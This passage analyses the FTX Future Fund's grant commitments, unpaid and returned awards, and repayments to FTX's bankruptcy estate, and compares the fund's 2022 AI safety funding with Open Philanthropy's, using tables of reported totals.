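A month later, Beaty and Gamboa (2022) reported in the Associated Press article *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles* that the FTX Foundation and related non-profits said they had donated $190 million. This total covers more organisations than the $140 million does, probably including Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family foundation. It may also include some of the more than $24 million that FTX said had come from its users' fees, their donations and its own matching programme.

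Beaty and Gamboa also wrote that the Future Fund would no longer donate the "additional" $100 million it had planned for 2022. A reader could conclude that the Future Fund had given nothing, but it had passed $100 million in commitments by June. The foundation itself may have contributed to the confusion. In May, Beckstead told the Associated Press that about five people worked there and that they were still deciding how to structure Bankman-Fried's various projects.

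After the fund's website went offline, ben.smith (2022) asked on the EA Forum where to find its grants, in a post titled *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*. The post pointed to copies of the two lists that the Internet Archive had saved in late October and early November. Marcus Abramovitch replied that the grants came to around $100 million, and a few hours later calculated a total of $132,745,920.

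This sum probably matches the $132 million in the June report only by coincidence. The June total included awards the fund had not listed publicly, and the autumn list included awards made after June. Abramovitch added up public entries, so the sum would miss any award the fund kept private or removed from the list.

Abramovitch didn't specify whether the sum covered both lists. If it covered only the grants list, it would be further evidence for the $210 million total. On the lower reading, the staff had committed about $110 million by September and would have needed to add at least $23 million in the next two months.

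The EA Forum's topic page, *Future Fund*, puts the fund's grants at around $100 million. That is too low for the total committed, but could be about right for the amount paid out.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $90M | The New York Times, October 2022 | Future Fund money "given away", possibly payments |
| About $100M | EA Forum | Future Fund grants, on an unspecified basis |
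| $132M | Beckstead and colleagues, June 2022 | All Future Fund commitments to mid-June |
| $132.7M | Abramovitch, replying to ben.smith | Awards on the fund's public list in autumn |
| $140M | The New York Times, October 2022 | Money "given away" by the whole FTX Foundation |
| Over $160M | Kahn, November 2022 | Commitments to 1 September, with or without regrants |
| $190M | Beaty and Gamboa, November 2022 | Donations by the foundation and related non-profits |
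| Over $210M | ChainCatcher, October 2022 | Commitments to 1 September, with regrants added |

### Unpaid and declined awards

Bloomberg reported that about $90 million of the grants the Future Fund had promised would go unpaid. The New York Times's $90 million figure was instead for money supposedly given away. Subtracting Bloomberg's figure from the September commitments leaves about $70 million paid if the lower total is used, or $120 million if the higher one is.

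If the other $90 million was money paid by October, the two figures add up to $180 million. That is more than the lower total of $160 million, but it fits within the higher total of $210 million and leaves $30 million for payments made in October, offers that recipients turned down, and rounding. This is further but weak evidence for the higher total, since both $90 million figures are approximate and the foundation may have meant something looser by "given away".

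So much of the money was still unpaid partly because the fund had no endowment. When The New York Times asked Bankman-Fried in October whether he had set one up for his giving, he said it was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he wasn't liquid enough. Each instalment therefore depended on whether the donors had cash when it was due.

Three awards show how a published commitment could fail to become a payment:

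- Our World in Data's trustees turned down the offer of $7.5 million.
- MITRE declined $485,000 for work on the Biological Weapons Convention.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism said that it never received its grant of nearly $14 million.

The first two recipients chose not to take the money, whereas the Centre's grant was a promise that the fund apparently didn't keep.

Removing all three changes the split between causes considerably. The offer to Our World in Data came after the June report, so the middle column of this table adds it to the June figures, and the last column takes out all three awards:

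| Area of interest | June figures plus the Our World in Data offer | Without the three awards |
|---|---|---|
| Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe | $30M, 22% | $29.5M, 25% |
| Effective Altruism | $34M, 24% | $20M, 17% |
| Artificial Intelligence | $20M, 14% | $20M, 17% |
| Other | $16M, 11% | $16M, 14% |
| Epistemic Institutions | $15.5M, 11% | $8M, 7% |
| All remaining areas | $24M, 17% | $24M, 20% |
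| **Total** | **$139.5M** | **$118M** |

Biosecurity becomes the largest area, and effective altruism drops from first place to a tie with AI. Almost all of this change comes from the Centre's grant. MITRE's grant is too small to matter, and the offer to Our World in Data affects only epistemic institutions, whose share returns to roughly its June level.

The last column is still not a breakdown of what the fund paid. It removes three publicly known awards and treats every other award as paid in full, but Kettnaker's $158,000, for example, never arrived. The Centre's grant accounts for only about 15 percent of the $90 million that Bloomberg expected to go unpaid, leaving roughly $76 million unidentified. That is more than the fund had committed to AI and biosecurity combined in June. AI's share of the payments could be well below 17 percent if much of that money was for multi-year research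 grants, or higher if most of it was for a few large organisations.

The share of a grant that had been paid may depend on the type of recipient. A student with a $5,000 summer grant would probably have received it all at once, while a laboratory with a three-year grant might have received a third. The fund made many AI awards of both kinds, so the number of awards doesn't help predict how much of the AI money it had paid.

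### Effective Ventures and the unpaid $14 million

The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, a British and an American charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects. In December 2023, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that the two charities had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022.

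The British regulator's report, the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), put the British charity's repayment at $4,246,503.16. That leaves $22.54 million for the American charity. This agrees with the settlement of more than $22.5 million that FTX asked the Delaware court to approve, according to Cameron's *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (2023).

The settlement seems at first to contradict the Centre's statement that it never received nearly $14 million, because it has the Centre's parent charities returning almost twice that amount.

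The main explanation is that other projects had received FTX money through the same charities. In an EA Forum thread about the settlement, started by Habryka, one participant summarised how the court filing divided the American charity's $22.54 million. Most of it was for the Centre and Longview Philanthropy. About $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, and about $750,000 each was for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity.

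That leaves roughly $18.5 million for the Centre and Longview together. If Longview received its full $15 million from the Future Fund, only about $3.5 million was left for the Centre in 2022, well short of its grant of about $14 million. If the Centre received its whole grant instead, Longview could have received only about $4.6 million through the American charity.

The $3.5 million could have been a separate gift from FTX or the wider foundation, since the settlement covered all their money, not just the Future Fund's. That would fit the Centre's statement. It could also have been a first instalment of the $13.9 million. In that case the Centre was right that it never received the full amount, but the unpaid part was about $10 million.

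The Future Fund had promised a total of $37.8 million to the Centre, Longview, the Atlas Fellowship and the Long-Term Future Fund, but the two Effective Ventures charities received less than $26.8 million for these projects. This rough comparison also suggests that at least $11 million was still unpaid when FTX collapsed, unless the Future Fund paid some of the projects by another route.

The smaller amounts are also among the few public clues to how much of each grant the fund had paid. The Atlas Fellowship received $2.5 million, half of the $5 million the Future Fund had committed to it, and the Long-Term Future Fund received $750,000, about a fifth of its $3.9 million. Both may have received more through the British charity or directly, but the figures are consistent with grants paid in instalments.

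An estimate of how much of the fund's money recipients kept could subtract some of the Centre's grant twice. If the $13.9 million was never paid, the $26.8 million that Effective Ventures returned includes none of it, and both sums can be subtracted from the total commitments. If the Centre had received a first instalment, both sums include that instalment.

### How much money went back

A grant that the fund paid in 2022 still counts as a disbursement for that year, even if the recipient later returned it.

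Any money that the Effective Ventures projects had received from the fund through the two charities was returned, so it made no difference in the end whether the fund had paid them. If the Centre, Longview and the Atlas Fellowship had received all their Future Fund money that way, none of the $33.9 million that the June report counted for them remained as a gift from FTX. Subtracting that sum and MITRE's grant from the June figures leaves about $98 million. Biosecurity would make up about 30 percent of this, and AI and effective altruism about 20 percent each. These shares still treat all the other awards as paid and kept, although some AI recipients also returned money.

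One of them was the Alignment Research Center, which returned most of its $1.25 million. Another may have been the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that supports university research on existential risks. BERI announced that it had returned all its FTX funds in a settlement.

Some work was still funded even though the FTX money was returned. Effective Ventures wrote that all the money for its settlements either came originally from FTX or was paid with the knowledge and support of the original donor. This suggests that the projects had already spent some of the FTX money and that another donor covered that amount. Habryka guessed that the donor was Open Philanthropy, but Effective Ventures did not name one. The British charity seems to have spent very little of its FTX money. According to the Charity Commission, it held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX funding in November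 2022, or about $4.2 million at the exchange rate of the time, which is almost exactly what it later returned.

The settlement also affected people funded by the American charity's projects. According to the EA Forum thread, FTX's lawyers told the court that suing many of these smaller recipients would cost more than it was worth, and that some of them might have extra legal defences. A researcher who had received FTX money through an intermediary could therefore keep it while the intermediary paid the estate. The estate also gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019, before the Future Fund existed.

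The broadest figure for recoveries is about $70 million, which FTX had collected from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them. Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes this finding from an independent examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed in March 2024. FTX's lawyers had listed over 1,200 charitable donations by the whole group of companies and started with the largest.

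The $70 million probably includes Effective Ventures' $26.8 million, because the two charities had settled several months before. That would be about 38 percent of the total. The other non-profits would then have returned about $43 million, or less than $1 million each on average. The $70 million is separate from the $71.5 million that FTX's managers sought over the life-science deals.

The $70 million can't be subtracted from the Future Fund's payments because it covers gifts from every part of FTX. For example, ProPublica's $1.6 million came from the family foundation, and other recipients had been supported by the FTX Foundation's work on global poverty or animal welfare. A narrower calculation subtracts only Effective Ventures' money. Assuming all of that money came from the Future Fund, other recipients were left with about $63 million if the fund had paid out $90 million, or about $93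 million if it had paid out $120 million. Later repayments by organisations such as the Alignment Research Center would lower these figures.

People with small grants had the best chance of keeping them. FTX's lawyers decided that pursuing the smallest donations would probably cost more than it recovered, but they didn't publish a cut-off, and Open Philanthropy's legal team knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received letters demanding the money back. Even if all of them kept it, the totals would change little, because the 119 awards of that size in the June report came to only about $2 million.

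## The comparison with Open Philanthropy's AI spending in 2022

Open Philanthropy awarded about $72 million for work on AI risk in 2022, more than twice the roughly $32 million that the Future Fund had committed by August. Much of the gap arose because the Future Fund had so little time. From March to July, when both funders were active, Open Philanthropy awarded about $44 million, so the Future Fund committed money to AI at nearly three-quarters of Open Philanthropy's rate.

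### Open Philanthropy's $72 million

Open Philanthropy's public database lists the month, amount and focus area of each award. A copy of the database contains 47 awards from 2022 under its label for AI, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", totaling $72,272,227. Like the Future Fund's totals, this is a sum of commitments. Open Philanthropy recommended the awards, and its donors, chiefly through Good Ventures, paid for them.

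These were the ten largest:

| Recipient or programme | Amount | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment projects on deep learning systems | $14.5M | April |
| MIT, research on AI trends and impacts | $13.3M | March |
| Redwood Research, general support | $10.7M | August |
| Center for AI Safety, general support | $5.2M | November |
| Center for a New American Security, AI governance | $4.8M | July |
| Rethink Priorities, AI governance research | $2.7M | March |
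| BERI, Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars | $2.0M | November |
| Wilson Center, AI policy training | $2.0M | January |
| Epoch, general support | $2.0M | June |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2022 class | $1.8M | April |

The first three account for 53 percent of the total, and all ten account for 82 percent. The average award was about $1.5 million, almost six times the Future Fund's average for AI, but the median was about $310,000.

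The largest award combined many smaller ones. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, most of them university researchers, who had answered a call for applications. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, trains large neural networks on data. Some projects aimed to improve the human feedback used to train such systems, some to make the systems truthful, and others to measure and forecast risks. One recipient, Gabriel Recchia, also had a $380,000 grant from the Future Fund. The Future Fund would probably have listed the 24 grants as separate awards, averaging no more than about $600,000, so the number of awards is a poor basis for comparing the two funders.

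Policy was a much bigger part of Open Philanthropy's AI work than of the Future Fund's. Eight of Open Philanthropy's awards, worth about $11 million, were for AI policy, governance or standards, including the Wilson Center's training programme for congressional staff. The Future Fund's July list included only $35,000 solely for AI policy. Open Philanthropy also gave three organisations about $5 million, in four awards, for the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars programme, in which newcomers do research under a mentor.

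McAleese's yearly series offers a rough check on the $72 million. It covers AI safety grants by all the major funds, and a reader who commented on the method reproduced the totals:

| Year | AI safety grants by major funds |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2M |
| 2016 | $6.6M |
| 2017 | $43.2M |
| 2018 | $4.3M |
| 2019 | $63.8M |
| 2020 | $19.6M |
| 2021 | $90.8M |
| 2022 | $118.7M |

Subtracting $32 million for the Future Fund and $72 million for Open Philanthropy from the 2022 figure leaves about $14 million for all other funders. That is believable, since the next largest funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave AI safety roughly $23 million over the four years from 2019 to 2022, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave much less. On these figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about 61 percent of the year's AI safety grants and the Future Fund 27 percent. The series leaves out research that AI companies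 paid for themselves, as well as most academic grants and individual gifts, so both funders' shares of all AI safety spending were lower.

### AI within Open Philanthropy's giving

Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million in grants in 2022, up from roughly $400 million the year before, according to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* by Alexander Berger, then its co-chief executive. The AI awards were about 11 percent of the 2022 total, compared with 15 percent in the Future Fund's June report.

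But most of Open Philanthropy's money went to causes that the Future Fund did not cover. Berger wrote that, through 2022, roughly 70 percent of its funding had gone to global health and wellbeing, which Open Philanthropy defines to include farm animal welfare, and 30 percent to longtermist areas. If the split was the same for 2022 alone, about $195 million went to longtermist areas that year. AI would then have received 37 percent of the longtermist money, more than double its share at the Future Fund.

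The $195 million is approximate. Longtermist grantmaking grew in 2022, so its share may have been above the historical average. The published amounts are also hard to reconcile. Berger reported allocating $350 million to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and $150 million to the Regranting Challenge, a competition for programmes at other foundations. If the $650 million included both in full, only about $150 million was left for everything else. But AI and longtermist community building alone came to about $145 million, and Open Philanthropy was also funding biosecurity, animal welfare and scientific research. It probably counted part of the GiveWell and Regranting Challenge allocations in another year.

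AI's share was higher at Open Philanthropy, so a shortage of fundable projects is less likely to explain the Future Fund's 15 percent. Open Philanthropy awarded $72 million for AI in one year, including three grants of more than $10 million. However, it had been funding the field since 2015 and could renew support for organisations it already knew. The Future Fund was new, and some of the best opportunities already had a funder.

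### Full year, same months and monthly rate

The size of the gap depends heavily on the months included. The Future Fund opened on 28 February, so the matched periods below start in March. McAleese's estimate stops at 1 August, so the longer period ends in July.

| Comparison | Future Fund | Open Philanthropy | Future Fund relative to Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| June total against the full year | $20M | $72M | 28% |
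| August estimate against the full year | $32M | $72M | 44% |
| March to June | $20M | $39M | 52% |
| March to July | $32M | $44M | 73% |
| Monthly rate, each over its own period | $6.4M | $6.0M | 106% |

The full-year rows show that Open Philanthropy clearly gave the field more in 2022. They are a poor guide to how much the Future Fund wanted to spend on AI, because they compare at most five months of its awards with twelve months of Open Philanthropy's. The last row instead understates Open Philanthropy's pace while the Future Fund was operating, because it uses a twelve-month average and Open Philanthropy made half of its AI awards for the year, by value, in March and April.

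Comparing the same months is fairer, but a few large awards can still change the result substantially. Open Philanthropy's $10.7 million award to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to align AI systems, came in August. Extending only Open Philanthropy's period through August would reduce the Future Fund's total from 73 to 58 percent of Open Philanthropy's. Starting Open Philanthropy's count in January instead would reduce it to 67 percent.

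Another advantage of the March to June row is that both figures use the funder's own AI label. McAleese may have included awards that the Future Fund filed under other areas, and Open Philanthropy's $44 million includes no comparable adjustment. The Future Fund therefore committed between half and three-quarters as much to AI as Open Philanthropy did over the same months.

At $6.4 million a month, the Future Fund would have committed about $64 million to AI by the end of December, close to Open Philanthropy's total. This assumes a steady pace, which is a strong assumption because the fund was still changing its methods. FTX's roughly $500 million stake in Anthropic was far larger than either funder's total, but it counts toward neither because FTX bought it as an investment, not through the Future Fund's grantmaking.

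### Revised amounts and multi-year awards

Open Philanthropy's total varies slightly with the date of the database copy. Its largest AI award is listed as $14,459,002 in the copy used here, but as $16,306,737 in Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. In a later version of Open Philanthropy's database, an award to AI Safety Hub is $203,959 instead of $235,000. Another page of the database lists two small AI awards that are missing from the copy used here, $75,000 for a contest on getting AI systems to accept being shut down and $19,200 for a research assistant at the Centre for the Governance of AI. A third missing award, for a student AI safety group at Oxford, was worth about $12,000.

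Staff also revised some amounts without keeping the earlier figures on the page. For example, Open Philanthropy's *AI funding for individuals work and study support* lists $113,372 and notes only that the amount changed in March 2023.

Some awards paid for several years of work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, the eleven doctoral students in the fellowship's 2022 class were to receive about $1.84 million over five years, an estimate because future tuition fees and exchange rates were uncertain. The Wilson Center's $2.0 million covered two years, as did $562,128 for research at Northeastern University on interpreting large language models. Multi-year awards also help to explain the jumps in McAleese's series, which includes $11 million over five years for one research centre in 2021.

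The table shows how much these details matter. Each row changes the original total separately, and the last column divides the Future Fund's $32 million by the result:

| Version of Open Philanthropy's 2022 AI total | Amount | Future Fund's $32M as a share |
|---|---|---|
| As listed in the copy | $72.3M | 44% |
| With the later revisions and missing awards | $74.2M | 43% |
| With one year's share of the three multi-year awards | $69.5M | 46% |
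| Without November and December | $60.0M | 53% |

Only the last change makes much difference. The third row could be too high, because other large awards may also have covered more than one year. But the Future Fund's total could be too high for the same reason, so spreading only Open Philanthropy's awards over several years would bias the comparison.

Non-payment probably distorts the comparison more than any of these. The Future Fund probably paid only 44 to 57 percent of its September commitments. If it paid the same share of its AI grants, recipients received about $14 million to $18 million of the $32 million, or a fifth to a quarter of what Open Philanthropy awarded. The share paid for AI could be quite different.

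### Awards made after FTX fell

Open Philanthropy awarded $12.3 million for AI in November and December, 17 percent of its AI total for the year. Some of that money probably replaced funding the Future Fund could no longer provide.

The best evidence is Open Philanthropy's November award of $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, exactly the amount of the FTX grant that the center set aside after the bankruptcy and later mostly returned. In December Open Philanthropy also gave $49,500 for the inverse scaling prize, to which the Future Fund had committed $250,000. Open Philanthropy's $5.16 million for the Center for AI Safety is less certain evidence. The center had probably received about $6.5 million from FTX by September and may have feared losing it, but Open Philanthropy might have funded an organisation of this sort anyway. It gave the center another $4.0 million in 2023.

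Those two awards add up to the $9.2 million that Grantable lists from Good Ventures under 2023, so the center probably didn't receive the money awarded in November 2022 until the following year. Open Philanthropy's $72 million, like the Future Fund's $32 million, therefore doesn't measure how much recipients had received by the end of 2022.

The database gives only the month of each award, so some November awards may have come before FTX's troubles were public. On 10 November Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's other co-chief executive, announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments. Inside Philanthropy reported that he hoped to lift it within a month or so. Karnofsky wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX related events* that the organisation would have to raise its standard for longtermist grants but didn't yet know by how much. An award made later in November was therefore either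 an exception to the pause or one that staff had largely decided on before it.

Adding the two funders' totals would overstate how much money AI safety organisations could spend. The Alignment Research Center's two grants of $1.25 million each would count as $2.5 million, although one replaced the other. Stopping Open Philanthropy's count at the end of October avoids most of this overlap and leaves $60 million.

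### Community building that served AI safety

In 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded about $72.5 million under a separate focus area, "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", almost exactly as much as under its AI focus area. It later renamed the area "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which describes some of the grants better.

Several of these grants clearly helped AI safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, received $4.5 million. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in subjects including AI safety, received $2.0 million. Effective Altruism Funds received $7.8 million to regrant, some of which may have reached AI researchers through the Long-Term Future Fund. The Atlas Fellowship received $5 million in March for scholarships and a summer programme. Its Future Fund grant was for the same amount and purpose.

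If the definition of AI spending is widened to include community building, it should be widened for both funders, because the Future Fund also spent heavily on it. From March to June, Open Philanthropy awarded about $39 million to AI and $20 million to longtermist community building. By mid-June, the Future Fund had committed $20 million and $34 million, respectively. The combined totals are nearly equal, at $58 million for Open Philanthropy and $54 million for the Future Fund, so the funders differed more in how they divided their money in those months than in how much they committed. They drew the boundaries of their categories differently, though, and the Future Fund's $34 million excludes its Atlas grant, for example.

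Some of Open Philanthropy's response to FTX's collapse also appears under community awards. Berger listed its programme for affected Future Fund grantees under community growth, not AI, although the programme was open to AI researchers. In December Open Philanthropy awarded $11.4 million in general support to the Effective Ventures Foundation, one of the charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The timing suggests that this award may have covered part of the nearly $14 million the Centre said it had never received, but the database lists no reason for it.

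Figures for 2024 suggest that relying on the AI label alone can understate spending. McAleese's later count from the database put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants that year at about $64 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million for the same year, under the broader description of technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Some of the gap may be grants that the organisation never published or was slow to list. If it had published a total for 2022 using its broader measure, the figure would probably have been well above $72 million.

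### Forecasts of the Future Fund's share of longtermist giving

Several people tried to estimate how important the new fund was to longtermism as a whole, of which AI was only one part. In March 2022, Rhys Lindmark published *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism*, which predicted how much each group of donors would give that year. Lindmark was applying for a grant from the fund at the time and warned that the post contained "lots of napkin math".

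In the forecast, Lindmark assumed that the fund would spend its minimum of $100 million that year and that smaller longtermist donors would give about $54 million. The Future Fund would then provide 28 percent of the total if Open Philanthropy doubled its longtermist grants to $200 million, or 39 percent if Open Philanthropy stayed at around $100 million. A reader pointed out that $100 million was only the fund's lower bound.

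Inside Philanthropy reported in November that people had expected the Future Fund to provide as much as 40 percent of longtermist grants in 2022. It didn't say who, but the figure is so close to Lindmark's second result that it may well have come from there.

The spreadsheet behind *Historical EA funding data*, which appeared in the summer of 2022, showed a larger role for the fund. It listed $139.5 million in longtermist grants for the year so far, which one reader broke down into $97 million from FTX and $42.5 million from Open Philanthropy. These amounts exclude spending on the effective altruism movement, which the spreadsheet counted separately. The compiler projected around $200 million for the whole year but warned that the 2022 estimates were "a bit speculative".

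Open Philanthropy was slow to publish its grants, and its 2022 list seemed complete only to about June. In earlier years, 49 percent of the money had come in the first half, so the compiler projected the full-year total by dividing the recorded $42.5 million by 0.49. This gives about $87 million for Open Philanthropy, compared with roughly $113 million for FTX, which is 57 percent of the two funders' total.

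The same reader noticed that the Future Fund seemed to have given AI ten times as much as Open Philanthropy, $20 million against $1.8 million. The compiler replied that the Open Philanthropy figure was too low because some awards had two labels, "Longtermism" and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and the downloadable file kept only one of them. A March grant of more than $13 million, which must be the one to MIT, therefore appeared only under Longtermism. The $1.8 million covered only the AI Fellowship.

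The file also seems to have been missing grants. It had $26.2 million under Longtermism, of which $13.3 million was MIT's grant. The remaining $12.9 million was too little to include the $14.5 million for deep learning projects, so that April award was apparently still unpublished in the summer. The later copy of the database has $42 million in AI awards for January to June, almost as much as the spreadsheet recorded for all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist giving. Anyone comparing the two funders in mid-2022 would have been comparing a recent report from the Future Fund with an incomplete record of Open Philanthropy's grants.

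Nuño Sempere (2022), in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, published on 20 November after the bankruptcy, cited $160 million for the FTX Foundation's giving by September and guessed that 50 to 80 percent of it, or $80 million to $128 million, was for longtermist causes. The Future Fund described itself as entirely longtermist, so the lower end looks too low if the $160 million was the Future Fund's alone. The upper end is close to what remains after removing grants for the effective altruism movement, which were 26 percent of the June total. Sempere kept the Anthropic funding round separate from the grants and doubted whether Open Philanthropy's staff could evaluate an extra $100 million a year to fill the gap.

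The table compares these forecasts with the outcome. The last two rows use the rough $195 million for Open Philanthropy and keep Lindmark's $54 million for smaller donors, because changing the forecast's coverage would be misleading.

| Estimate | Future Fund | Open Philanthropy, longtermist | Future Fund's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindmark, if Open Philanthropy doubled its grants | $100M | $200M | 28% |
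| Lindmark, if it did not | $100M | $100M | 39% |
| *Historical EA funding data*, projected, two funders only | about $113M | about $87M | about 57% |
| Outcome, September commitments | $160M–$210M | about $195M | 39%–46% |
| Outcome, estimated payments | $70M–$120M | about $195M | 22%–33% |

Lindmark's forecast of $200 million in longtermist giving by Open Philanthropy was almost exactly right, but only because two errors cancelled out. Lindmark assumed that Open Philanthropy would give $1 billion in total and that 20 percent would be longtermist. It actually gave about $650 million, partly because a fall in the stock market had reduced its assets, and the longtermist share was nearer 30 percent.

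The forecast for the Future Fund was too low for commitments, as the reader had expected. It was roughly right for payments, but only because the fund collapsed. The spreadsheet's projection was too low for both funders, and much further off for Open Philanthropy, even allowing for its narrower definition of longtermism. It therefore overstated the Future Fund's share.

These estimates leave out the money longtermists had expected to receive after 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, published in October 2023, put the loss from the fund's collapse at several hundred million dollars a year, compared with expectations a year earlier. That loss is more than the fund committed in its only year, so the estimate depends on growth that hadn't happened yet.

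### AI safety funding in 2025 and 2026

AI safety funding has since grown far beyond either total. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025, more than three times the $105 million that *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* had projected from the funder's earlier giving. It committed $352 million in August alone, about eleven times McAleese's estimate for the Future Fund, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026, projects another $350 million that year from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, though some money may be counted under more than one funder.
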